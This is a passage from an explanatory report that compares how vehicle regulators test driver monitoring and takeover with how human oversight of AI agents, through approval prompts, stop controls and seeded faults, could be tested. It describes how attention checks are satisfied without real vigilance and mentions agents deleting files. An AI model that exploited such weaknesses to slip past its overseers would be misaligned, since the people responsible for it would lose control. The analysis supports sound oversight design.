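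At least ten participants must each produce at least one usable event, either a correct warning or a missed episode of drowsiness. None of them may have helped develop the system. They rate themselves about every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". The system must warn by level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The Commission recommends muting the warnings during the trial, since a loud alarm could wake the participant before the next rating.

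The result for each participant is the sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes in which the system warned:

sensitivity = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + missed episodes)

This is the rate at which the car detects drowsiness. The average across participants must be above 40%. The required average falls to 35% for a trial on an open road and rises by five percentage points if the ratings are more than 15 minutes apart. The Commission attributes the modest threshold to indirect measurement, differences between sleepy people and immature technology.

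The counting rules also favor the manufacturer. A warning counts as correct if the participant's rating just before or after it is 7 or more, but an episode can count as missed only once the rating reaches 8. If a participant goes from 7 to 8 without a warning and then back to 7, the manufacturer may record no miss.

A system can pass on its average even if it works poorly for many drivers. If it catches 80% of episodes in five participants and 5% in the other five, its average is 42.5%, which is enough to pass. Manufacturers may instead choose a criterion that requires the lower end of a 90% confidence interval to be above 20%. The Commission prefers this option because it favours systems that work about equally well for everyone.

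Ten people is also a small sample. If each of ten participants in a simulator trial had one drowsy episode, a system would pass by catching at least five, since sensitivity must be above 40% and four would be exactly 40%. A system whose true sensitivity is only 30% would pass about 15% of such trials.

The more serious gap is that the regulation sets no maximum for false positives, which it defines as warnings to drivers who are not drowsy. It requires only that the system be designed to avoid or minimise errors. A system that sounded an alarm every few minutes could reach a sensitivity of 100%, and drivers could legally switch the warnings off until the next journey. Testing an approval prompt only on its detection rate would have the same flaw.

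The manufacturer runs the trial. The technical service checks the method and results, and may inspect raw data from test drives it selects, including data the manufacturer left out. It also performs one test of its own, using a procedure the manufacturer proposes. The car passes as soon as it gives a warning. If it gives none, the technical service may repeat the test up to twice, but must analyse and report the cause of each failure. If all three attempts were allowed and each was independent, a system that gave a warning only 40% of the time would pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

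Despite these weaknesses, the model is spreading. UN members adopted a worldwide version, Regulation 182, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

### Distraction warnings

A driver can be tired while looking ahead or alert while reading messages. Since July 2026, every new car sold in Europe has also needed a distraction warning. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that this has made cabin cameras and sensors a critical requirement.

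Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590 requires the system to work from 20 km/h and to warn when the driver's gaze stays too long in a zone away from the road, such as down towards a phone in the lap. The limit is 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds above that. A car covers about 83 metres in 6 seconds at 50 km/h and about 97 metres in 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h, so the shorter limit roughly makes up for the higher speed.

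Gaze is much easier to test than drowsiness because the driver doesn't have to be truly distracted. The technical service needs only a clock and a driver who can look down on cue.

### Euro NCAP's scripted glances

The most detailed published script for such a test is Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), which sets out how its laboratories should check manufacturers' claims. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for buyers. It cannot ban a car, but a manufacturer loses points in the rating for a poor result.

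At least two months before testing, the manufacturer sends a file that explains how its system works and declares some of its time limits. Euro NCAP then randomly selects at least half of the places in the car where the manufacturer claims the system can detect a glance. The laboratory learns the selection before the tests begin. In every test, the driver wears a randomly chosen accessory that partly hides the face.

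The script also specifies how the driver looks away. In an "owl" movement, the driver turns their head and must face the target within 0.48 seconds. In a "lizard" movement, the driver moves almost only their eyes and must look at the target within 0.16 seconds. The driver may also lean over to reach into the passenger footwell, and must get there within one second. A system that tracks only the head might detect owl movements but miss lizard movements, so the laboratory tests every movement type that the manufacturer claims to cover.

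| Behaviour | When the system must classify it | Tolerance for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | After 3 to 4 seconds, as the manufacturer declares | 0.2 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away, including at a phone | After a total time that the manufacturer declares | 2 seconds either way |
| Microsleep | After the eyes have been closed for 1 to 2 seconds, as declared | 0.2 seconds |
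| Sleep | After the eyes have been closed for 3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The entry for short looks covers phone users who glance up for a fifth of a second. Regulation 171 asks for a strategy against this behaviour, and Euro NCAP tests for it. The test driver looks back at the road too briefly to reset the system's count, and the system must warn the driver when the looks away add up to the declared total. The tolerance is ten times wider, though, and the manufacturer chooses the total.

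Some tests check for a response other than a warning. If the driver looks away, a car may brake or warn of a collision earlier than it would for an attentive driver. The laboratory measures when the car reacts with the driver watching the road and with the driver looking elsewhere, then compares the two. The car must switch to this earlier timing within one second of the driver looking away. To simulate an unresponsive driver, the tester keeps their eyes closed for at least 13 seconds, or stares at their lap for at least 14, and waits for the car to carry out its emergency manoeuvre. An agent could similarly respond to an absent overseer by asking before taking actions that it would otherwise take at once.

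A separate Euro NCAP document, the Driver Engagement protocol, sets the criteria and the points, and the laboratory's checks help decide whether the car earns the points its manufacturer has claimed. If a car fails one of the collision tests, the manufacturer can argue for a repeat. If Euro NCAP agrees, the laboratory runs the test twice more at the manufacturer's expense, and the car must pass both times. A system that worked 40% of the time would earn its points in about half of cases, even if Euro NCAP always granted the repeat. The same system would pass the EU's drowsiness check, where one success in three attempts is enough, in 78% of cases.

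Euro NCAP also checks for false alarms, which the drowsiness rules do not limit. A tester drives each car on public roads and notes every irrelevant warning. If the warnings would seriously annoy drivers, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. It sets no numerical threshold for this judgement, but the possible loss of points gives manufacturers a reason not to make the system warn constantly.

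Euro NCAP assesses drowsiness detection mainly from the manufacturer's file, though it reserves the right to investigate. Its laboratories can have a test driver close their eyes for three seconds, but a driver can't become sleepy on demand.

### Physical signs and the driver's mind

Passing the test shows that a system can detect a physical sign and respond on time. This is useful because a driver looking at a phone cannot see the brake lights ahead. But a driver can watch the road without thinking about it. The introduction to Regulation 171 says that driver monitoring "is currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". ETSC makes the same objection to hands-off driving, where the law relies most heavily on gaze. It argues that a driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else lacks the awareness needed to prevent a crash.

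The drowsiness trial comes closest to testing a mental state, because it compares the system's warnings with how sleepy participants say they feel. It also has by far the lowest pass mark. The EU's rules allow a system to miss more than half of the episodes of sleepiness, while Euro NCAP's test for closed eyes allows the warning to be only a fifth of a second off its set time. A requirement to detect a wandering mind would probably have to be looser still, since participants might not notice that their minds had wandered.

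None of these tests checks whether the driver notices a hazard placed on the road. An equivalent certificate for an agent would show that the interface detects when the employee looks away from the screen and pauses or raises an alert within a few seconds. The employee could look at the name of the contracts folder while thinking about something else and approve the deletion without triggering either response.

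## How do vehicle regulators test whether a driver can take back control?

A warning that gets a driver to look up helps only if the driver can then take over. UN vehicle regulations address takeover for three kinds of driving system. Regulation 79 covers lane keeping while the driver holds the wheel. Regulation 171 covers systems that both steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching until the car signals them to take over.

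| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's task | Hold the wheel and steer with help | Watch the road and supervise | Take over when the car asks |
| The car stops relying on the driver after | Up to 60 seconds with hands off the wheel | Up to 18 seconds of looking away, or 30 with hands off | An unanswered request to take over |
| What the car then does | Switches off its steering help and sounds an alarm | Brings itself to a safe stop | Performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" |

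An examiner can measure how hard a driver must turn the wheel to override the system. It is harder to test whether an ordinary driver would react in time, so Regulation 171 relies heavily on the manufacturer's documents for that.

### Regulation 79: hands on the wheel

According to the introduction to Regulation 79, reproduced in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* (2021), drivers can override any steering assistance "at all times" by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object. Under the regulation, overriding the lane keeping may take at most 50 newtons of steering effort, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag, and an examiner can measure this in a vehicle test. The driver must also be able to switch the system off with a single action, and only a deliberate action by the driver may turn it back on.

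If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel within 15 seconds. By 30 seconds, at least part of the picture must turn red and an alarm must sound. Within another 30 seconds, the system must switch itself off and sound a different alarm for at least five seconds or until the driver takes the wheel.

These times come from the regulation's 03 series of amendments. They suit a driver who is awake but has become lazy, but a driver who faints at 100 km/h could travel about 1.7 kilometres before the car stops steering. The later 04 series introduced a "risk mitigation function", an automated emergency response to a driver who is incapacitated or does not respond. GlobalAutoRegs records that seven parties voted for it, none against, and 27 abstained.

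Regulation 79 also gives drivers time to cancel a lane change. When a driver commands one with the indicator, the car must wait at least three seconds before it starts to cross the line. The driver can cancel with the indicator, and the car must cancel by itself if the driver is not holding the wheel when the crossing is due to start. A recruitment agent could similarly delay each rejection email, though a recruiter would probably need more than three seconds to read one.

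Remote-controlled parking instead requires the driver, who stands outside the car, to keep pressing the control. The car must stop immediately if the driver lets go, the signal fails, or the driver is outside the permitted range, which can be at most six metres. The car therefore stops even if the driver reacts slowly or not at all. This is practical because the car moves at about 10 km/h or less, so a sudden stop rarely hurts anyone. An agent that had to keep receiving confirmation would suit jobs in which a pause does little harm, although the overseer might soon confirm out of habit.

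Until governments write specific provisions for them, the 03 series excludes lane keeping that runs for long periods without further commands from the driver and lane changes that the system starts by itself.

### Regulation 171: supervised driving

UNECE's Regulation 171 keeps the limit of 50 newtons and adds rules for the pedals. A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides it, and the system may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. A driver who accelerates harder than the system also overrides it, but the system resumes speed control afterwards. This difference is sensible because a driver who brakes has often seen a danger, while one who accelerates may only want to pass a lorry.

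An interface for agents could make the same distinction. If the employee halts the storage agent, it should stay halted until the employee restarts it. If they only correct one folder's name, the agent could carry on with the rest of the job.

The regulation also limits how abruptly the system may hand back control. When the system detects that it has exceeded its limits, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. If a bend is too sharp for the system and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking, it must keep assisting as far as possible while warning the driver. The driver then takes over a car that is still partly steering, which is easier to correct than one that has just stopped steering.

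Under Regulation 171, the risk mitigation function also brings the car to a safe stop if the driver ignores warnings. On highways, cars that can propose lane changes for the driver to confirm, or start them unprompted, must also be able to change lanes during this stop. They must be designed to move towards a slower lane or an emergency lane where this is possible and safe.

Even the start of a stop can be hard to observe, because a car that has just begun an emergency stop may look from outside like one slowing for traffic. In November 2025 France proposed that manufacturers supply an objective method for determining when the risk mitigation function begins, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). Examiners could then use that moment to check whether the warnings and hazard lights come on at the right time. An examiner timing an agent's stop control would have a similar problem if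 the agent displayed "stopping" before its commands had ended.

### Regulation 157: when the driver may look away

According to Regulation 171's introduction, only automated driving systems may let the driver disengage, because only they can manage every situation reasonably expected in their operating conditions without further input. Regulation 157 covers one such system. The original version, in force since January 2021, applied to highways at speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) reports that an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres. The amendment took effect in January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*.

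The handover starts when the car issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. The driver may have been watching a film on the car's screen, so UNECE requires the car to suspend any on-board display used for such activities as soon as it issues the demand. The driver then has to look up, work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is meant to stop it with as little danger as possible.

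The car travels much farther during each step at the higher speed limit. Suppose a driver takes eight seconds to put down a book, look around and take the wheel. The car covers about 133 metres in that time at 60 km/h and about 289 metres at 130 km/h. If the driver never responds and the car then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 46 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 217 metres from 130 km/h. To stop before the end of a motorway, it would have to issue the takeover demand about 180 metres ahead at 60 km/h and more than 500 metres ahead at 130 km/h.

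An override is also harder to design for someone who is not driving. A person reading a book may knock the wheel by accident, and if the system gave up control at the lightest touch, that person could be in control without knowing it.

An approval prompt resembles a transition demand, the car's request that the driver take back control, except that it has no deadline. The employee still has to work out what the agent has been doing, and someone who returns after an hour to the question "Delete 412 files?" may know less about the situation than a driver who looked away for ten seconds. The car also removes one distraction by suspending the driver's film, but the employee's other work stays on the screen.

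### Controllability

Regulation 171 defines controllability as a measure of the probability that people can avoid harm when a hazardous condition occurs. The manufacturer must design the system so that the driver can still control its actions, including when it fails, reaches its limits or switches off. The design must account for the driver's "potential reaction time", which the regulation does not give in seconds because it depends on the situation.

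An example shows how the reaction time matters. Suppose a fault makes a car on a straight road suddenly steer towards the next lane as strongly as the regulation normally allows for lane keeping. Its sideways acceleration rises at 5 metres per second cubed to 3 metres per second squared. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.85 metres of space on each side and reaches the line after about one second. After 1.5 seconds it has moved 2.2 metres sideways, so most of the car is in the next lane.

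A driver can keep the car in its lane by correcting the steering within half a second, but not if the correction takes 1.5 seconds. If the manufacturer halves the maximum sideways acceleration, the driver gains only about 0.2 seconds before the car reaches the line, so limiting the steering is rarely enough by itself. The regulation also suggests strategies such as adjusting the car's position in the lane, accounting for the type of road and the behaviour of other road users, and monitoring the driver.

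An examiner can measure the steering effort, the sideways acceleration and how quickly that acceleration builds up. The manufacturer has to explain in its documents why these values leave an ordinary driver enough time to take back control. The authority must check scenarios that are critical for controllability, such as an object that the system has difficulty detecting. But the regulation does not set the number of scenarios, the number of drivers or the share of drivers who must succeed.

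The standard track tests reveal even less about drivers, because their rules forbid the driver to make steering corrections. This is a good rule for testing the car, since it keeps a skilled test driver from compensating for a poor system. But a car can do well in these tests even if many drivers would have struggled to take over from it.

Regulation 79 says that an emergency steering manoeuvre may not lead the car to collide with another road user. Until governments agree on uniform test procedures, it accepts documents and supporting evidence from the manufacturer instead of a test. Regulation 171 leaves a different gap, because a driver can look away halfway through a manoeuvre. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers describe in their safety documents what the system does in that case, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

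### How a car gets approval under Regulation 171

Regulation 79 has specific requirements for each use, such as lane keeping or parking. Regulation 171 uses more general methods of assessment because, according to its introduction, it covers a wider range of driving. It combines an audit, track tests, a check on public roads and monitoring after sale, so that each can cover situations the others do not.

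In the audit, the manufacturer explains what the system does, where its limits are and how it stays safe. The hazard analysis must include foreseeable misuse by the driver and situations in which the system is dangerous even without a fault, for example because it misinterprets its surroundings. The authority checks that the explanation is "understandable" and "logical" and that the manufacturer has completed suitable validation. It also audits how the company manages safety. The manufacturer may keep confidential analyses on its premises but must let the authority inspect them there.

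The authority has to simulate failures in at least one unit of the system, one at a time, and compare the car's reaction with the manufacturer's failure analysis. Overall, the system must be free from "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable conditions. A similar standard for the storage agent would compare the number of contracts it loses with the number an employee would lose when clearing out the files by hand.

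For the track tests, the manufacturer declares what the system can do, such as the highest speed at which it can avoid a stationary car without the driver's help. The authority uses this declaration to choose the test settings. A base test checks the declared ability under specified conditions, such as a dummy pedestrian crossing the car's path at 5 km/h. An extended test changes the conditions, perhaps with a smaller dummy or a different angle, to check that the system's behaviour does not change unreasonably. A car tuned only to the standard dummy might fail the extended test.

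The authority runs each base test at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, it may be repeated once, and the car needs two successful runs to pass. For a system that succeeds in a share *p* of independent runs, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = p² + 2p²(1 − p)

The first term covers two successes in a row, and the second covers one success and one failure, followed by a successful repeat. A system that works 90% of the time passes 97% of such tests, but one that works 70% of the time still passes 78% of them.

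The regulation counts a declared ability as real only if the system shows the required behaviour in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. Two or three runs cannot establish that rate. An examiner would need 29 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that a system works at least 90% of the time. The regulation therefore lets manufacturers use documents to show the 90% rate, though the authority may require more runs.

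Repeating a test is a bigger problem for AI agents, which may act differently when given the same task twice. Vehicle regulators have begun to address varying results. A May 2026 draft supplement to Regulation 171 would add a paragraph on "non-repeatable outcomes", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

For the public road check, the authority drives the car in real traffic in at least one country, or watches someone else drive it. The system must be free of faults. The check can reveal awkward behaviour that would never appear on a test track, but the examiner cannot create a specific hazard, such as a child running into the road, at a chosen moment.

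After sale, the manufacturer must tell the authority about any crash it learns of in which someone needed medical help or an airbag went off, if the system was on at the time or had been on within the previous five seconds. Without the five-second window, a crash would be recorded as an ordinary accident if the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. If the manufacturer finds that the system probably contributed, it must also tell the authority how it intends to correct the design. Yearly reports add broader figures on the system's use. Incident reports for AI agents would need a similar time window, since an employee may press stop just after the agent has sent a command that deletes contracts.

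Under the UN agreement, participating countries recognise one another's approvals, so a weak assessment in one country can affect roads in many others. The United Nations lists 57 parties to Regulation 157. In July 2026 two industry associations proposed that, at least 30 days before approving a system, an authority consult its counterparts in the other countries where the system will operate. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that the responsible working party approved an amended version of the proposal. Online agents would need this kind of consultation at least as much, because a provider can release the same product in dozens of countries on the same day.

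### What makes a takeover testable

These tests depend on four conditions that agents only partly meet.

| Condition | In a car | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controls | Steering wheel and pedals | Vary by product, but a provider can fix them |
| Known hazard | A dummy pedestrian or a stationary car | Available in a test with seeded faults, but the full range is unknown |
| Reaction time in seconds | Speed and distance determine how long the driver has | Open-ended at an approval prompt, often very short once the agent acts |
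| Defined safe state | Standing still, preferably out of traffic | Depends on the task |

Almost every driver knows where the brake is, even in an unfamiliar car. A person overseeing an AI agent may have to find a stop button, type a message or withdraw the agent's password, and some of the products that Staufer and colleagues reviewed had no documented way to stop the agent. A regulator could fix this by requiring a standard control. Future cars may lack familiar controls too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 05 series of Regulation 79, adopted in March 2026, allows approval of automated vehicles without manual controls, and regulators cannot test a driver's takeover in those vehicles.

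Testing cars is also easier because road hazards are much the same everywhere. A stationary lorry is dangerous on any motorway, but deleting a folder named "old" may be harmless in one company and disastrous in another. Examiners can plant a fault in an AI agent's work, much as car examiners put a dummy on the track, but the result applies only to errors of roughly that kind. Regulation 171's extended tests suggest a partial solution. Examiners could change the folder's name, location and contents between runs and check whether overseers still notice the error.

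The time available to an overseer runs from when the interface shows the problem to when nobody can reverse the damage. The provider can often measure this time from logs. A test that gave overseers a minute would be unrealistic for a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS. Unlike a car manufacturer, which cannot postpone a collision, the provider could lengthen the time by adding a delay or an undo period.

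The safe state is often the hardest condition to meet. Halting an agent that is only reading files is harmless, but halting one that is moving the accounts to another system may not be. The provider would have to specify, for each kind of action, what state the agent should leave things in when somebody stops it.

A provider could meet all four conditions for the storage agent by giving it one stop button, holding every deletion for ten minutes and restoring the files whenever someone presses the button. An examiner could then plant a wrong deletion and time the overseer's response. The recruitment agent can meet the four conditions only until it sends a rejection.

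## Do drivers supervise better in cars that pass these tests?

A car passes the approval tests for driver monitoring if it detects that a test driver has looked away and responds on time. There is much weaker evidence for the benefit regulators expect, which is that ordinary drivers will supervise better and so miss fewer hazards and have fewer crashes.

The evidence is also mostly indirect. ETSC, a campaign group, wrote in its *Briefing* (2026) that it knew of no data showing that the safeguards for earlier systems of this kind were sufficient on real roads. Most of the research below comes from the United States, where Regulation 171 does not apply, and some of it concerns older systems that checked the driver's hands instead of their eyes.

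### Detecting a driver who looks away

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people who had never used assisted driving as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), about half of these came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Autopilot detected hands by measuring turning force on the wheel, so it could not tell a still hand from no hand.

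Cameras can avoid this error, but many carmakers used them poorly or not at all. Earlier in 2024, IIHS tested the safeguards of 14 assisted driving systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, and asked the driver to look down or take their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone.

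No system responded correctly to everything. Ford's systems came closest. They alerted the driver immediately when something covered the camera or the driver's face, but didn't detect that the driver's hands were full. BMW's system detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel but not when the camera was covered, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver camera.

The systems also varied widely in how fast they responded. Lexus's Teammate gave a sound and a visual alert after 4 seconds and began slowing the car after 16, both within Regulation 171's limits of 5 and 18 seconds. Seven other systems had not given a two-part alert after 15 seconds. At least one system did well in every category, so the technology for meeting a strict deadline already existed. IIHS expected some carmakers to need only a software update.

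### What drivers learn from reminders

The 14 Tesla drivers soon learned how to satisfy the car's attention reminders. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and let only 72 of the 3,858 warnings escalate. The rate of escalations fell by 64% from the first week to the fourth. An examiner who looked only at that figure would conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

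Drivers paid less attention around the alerts. During the alerts, and in the ten seconds before and after, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. The rate of first reminders rose by 26% over the same period. Drivers had learned when the next reminder would come and how little they had to do to silence it. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the system can train people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

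A second IIHS study gave 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the car's driver assistance on than off. Volvo updated the attention reminders partway through the project, but drivers with the new version were still distracted for more than 30% of the time the assistance was on. The researchers could not tell whether the update had any effect, partly because they had also changed how they recruited drivers.

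Both studies are small, and neither compares drivers who received reminders with drivers who received none. The reminders may therefore have prevented even worse inattention. Nudging the wheel would not work in cars that track the driver's eyes, though drivers could learn how short a glance resets the timer. An AI agent that measures attention by how quickly the overseer answers its prompts could have the same problem, because a practised overseer may answer faster by reading less.

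### Crashes with time to react

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The table gives the results from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

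| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of the drivers could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. NHTSA noted that drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's own criteria for attention. Earlier in the inquiry, its investigators had found that in many cases the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required (Fortune, 2022).

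Regulation 171 gives a car up to five seconds to warn a driver who looks away. In 50 of the 109 crashes in the table, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked down just as it appeared could have hit it before a compliant car gave any warning.

Some drivers seem to have crashed because they did not realise they had taken over the steering. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA studied in most detail, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, perhaps by accident, while the cruise control kept the car moving. 43 of these crashes came less than five seconds later. An AI agent could create similar confusion if an overseer's correction switched off the agent's safety checks but left its task running.

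NHTSA thought this design could also discourage drivers from steering at all. In other carmakers' systems, the assistance paused while the driver steered and then resumed by itself. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which drivers whose cars work this way were 40–48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey measured what drivers said they would do, and people who buy different cars may also have different habits.

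The NHTSA figures come only from crashes, so they do not show how often drivers noticed a hazard and avoided it. They also do not give a reliable crash rate, because Tesla receives data mainly on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021.

### Eyes on the obstacle

A driver with both hands on the wheel may still be looking at a phone. Researchers at Volvo Cars ruled out looking away as the reason some drivers supervised poorly. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect system. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

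The car's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers also explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the car did. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. Some may also have trusted the test-track organisers to keep them safe and seen little reason to brake for a bag, so the share of drivers who crash could be lower on a public road. The experiment still shows that a person can meet every physical criterion for attention and fail to intervene.

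*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, points the same way. Drivers responded to three developing hazards, either while driving themselves or while supervising hands-off assistance. With the assistance on, they began their first manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. The study also found a difference in how soon drivers first looked at one pedestrian hazard that never became a conflict, but the researchers suspect this was due to chance.

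An invented example shows how this limits the benefit of monitoring. Suppose 72% of drivers who are looking at a hazard avoid it, and nobody who is looking away does. If monitoring raises the share of drivers who are looking from 70% to 95%, the share who avoid the hazard rises from about 50% to 68%. That is a large improvement, but 68% is well below the 95% that a test of attention would measure. Even if monitoring kept every driver looking, only 72% would avoid the hazard.

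The same limit applies to any test that uses attention as a stand-in for intervention. An employee can read the name of the contracts folder carefully and still approve the deletion, because they assume the agent has already checked what is inside. Only a test with seeded faults would reveal this.

### The Autopilot recall

An NHTSA investigation led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023 over Autopilot's oversight interface. The recall covered every model equipped with Autopilot. Tesla accepted that the "prominence and scope" of the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do.

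The remedy was a software update intended to improve the controls and make it clearer to drivers which functions were on. According to Teslarati, the update suspended drivers from Autosteer, the steering function, if they repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in NHTSA's tests, the update made no identifiable difference to when the warnings began if something obscured the camera.

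By January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. The 20 crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because even an update that halved the crash rate would leave some crashes among two million cars. To judge the remedy, NHTSA would need to know how often drivers missed hazards before and after the update, over comparable distances and on similar roads.

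Concern about misuse has continued, and in September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency to act on misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

A regulator that ordered changes to an agent's approval prompt could face both problems. The provider might report that every customer had the new version even though employees had switched back to the old prompt in the settings. Making the new prompt mandatory would prevent them from switching back, but the regulator would still need a trial with overseers to find out whether it improved oversight.

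### The 2026 dispute over Regulation 171

Safety groups had criticised Regulation 171's monitoring rules before governments adopted the original version. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, welcomed the move from checking only the driver's hands to checking their eyes as well. ETSC, where he works, had persuaded the drafters not to count the dashboard as a safe place to look. But he objected to letting drivers look away for five seconds before the first warning, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

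Mütze also pointed out an inconsistency with the EU's distraction rules for ordinary cars, which normally require a warning after 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. A driver with assistance could therefore look away for longer before being warned, even though research suggests that assistance encourages distraction. He asked governments to set the limit at 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two. The shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances but probably produce more unnecessary warnings, which some drivers would learn to silence without paying attention.

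The 2026 dispute was about whether to give these systems more freedom before anyone had shown that the existing safeguards worked. China's delegate raised this question in January, while his country was preparing its own national standard. The task force chair replied that the new version only added uses, which explained the reason for the amendment but didn't address whether the earlier versions were safe enough.

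According to UNECE's list of documents, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented research to the task force three times in 2025. In April it presented tests of assisted cars, in May a study of how effective driver monitoring is, and in July studies of controllability and driver reactions. None of this work appears in the minutes of the January exchange. Crash data from approved cars would have answered China's question more directly, but the regulation had been in force for only 16 months, so there may have been little to collect.

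Europe is also poorly placed to collect such data. ETSC complained that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted driving, whereas US manufacturers must report them to NHTSA. In its briefing, ETSC also objected to letting cars start manoeuvres by themselves, because at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, drivers may have almost no chance to override the car unless their foot is already on the brake. Even a driver who is watching the road, as the monitoring rules require, can be too late to override it.

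Norway already had reservations about extending hands-off driving, and in May it asked what safety benefit the category of "highway-like" roads would bring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's expert said the category did not fit his country's road classification.

Governments still adopted the 02 series in June 2026, though GlobalAutoRegs gives no vote count. The proposal contained some of what the critics wanted, including stronger monitoring of disengaged drivers, more demanding controllability requirements and regular manufacturer reports containing specified data. A late change also set 1 September 2029 as a date to stop accepting certain type approvals, presumably those under earlier versions.

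The argument has since extended to Tesla's "FSD Supervised", which received provisional EU approval from RDW, the Dutch approval authority. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the system appears to go beyond even what the 02 series allows. RDW argues that the system has a positive effect when people use it correctly, but this does not establish how many drivers do. IIHS says there is no evidence that assisted driving of this general kind makes driving safer.

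The United Kingdom and Japan have called for a pause in the UN's work on these systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*. The task force planned to pause until it received concrete proposals and input from interested parties. It also asked for feedback on the existing provisions now that manufacturers and authorities have begun to apply them.

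## How often do people refuse a dangerous action at an approval prompt?

When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 1,053 people, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate was this low even though an agent at an approval prompt, unlike a moving car, waits for the overseer.

### What the prompt shows

Coding agents differ in how often they ask for approval. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commands that only read files usually run without approval, while most other commands and file changes need it. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit files and run local commands freely. It asks only before an action that would reach outside the sandbox, such as using the network (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

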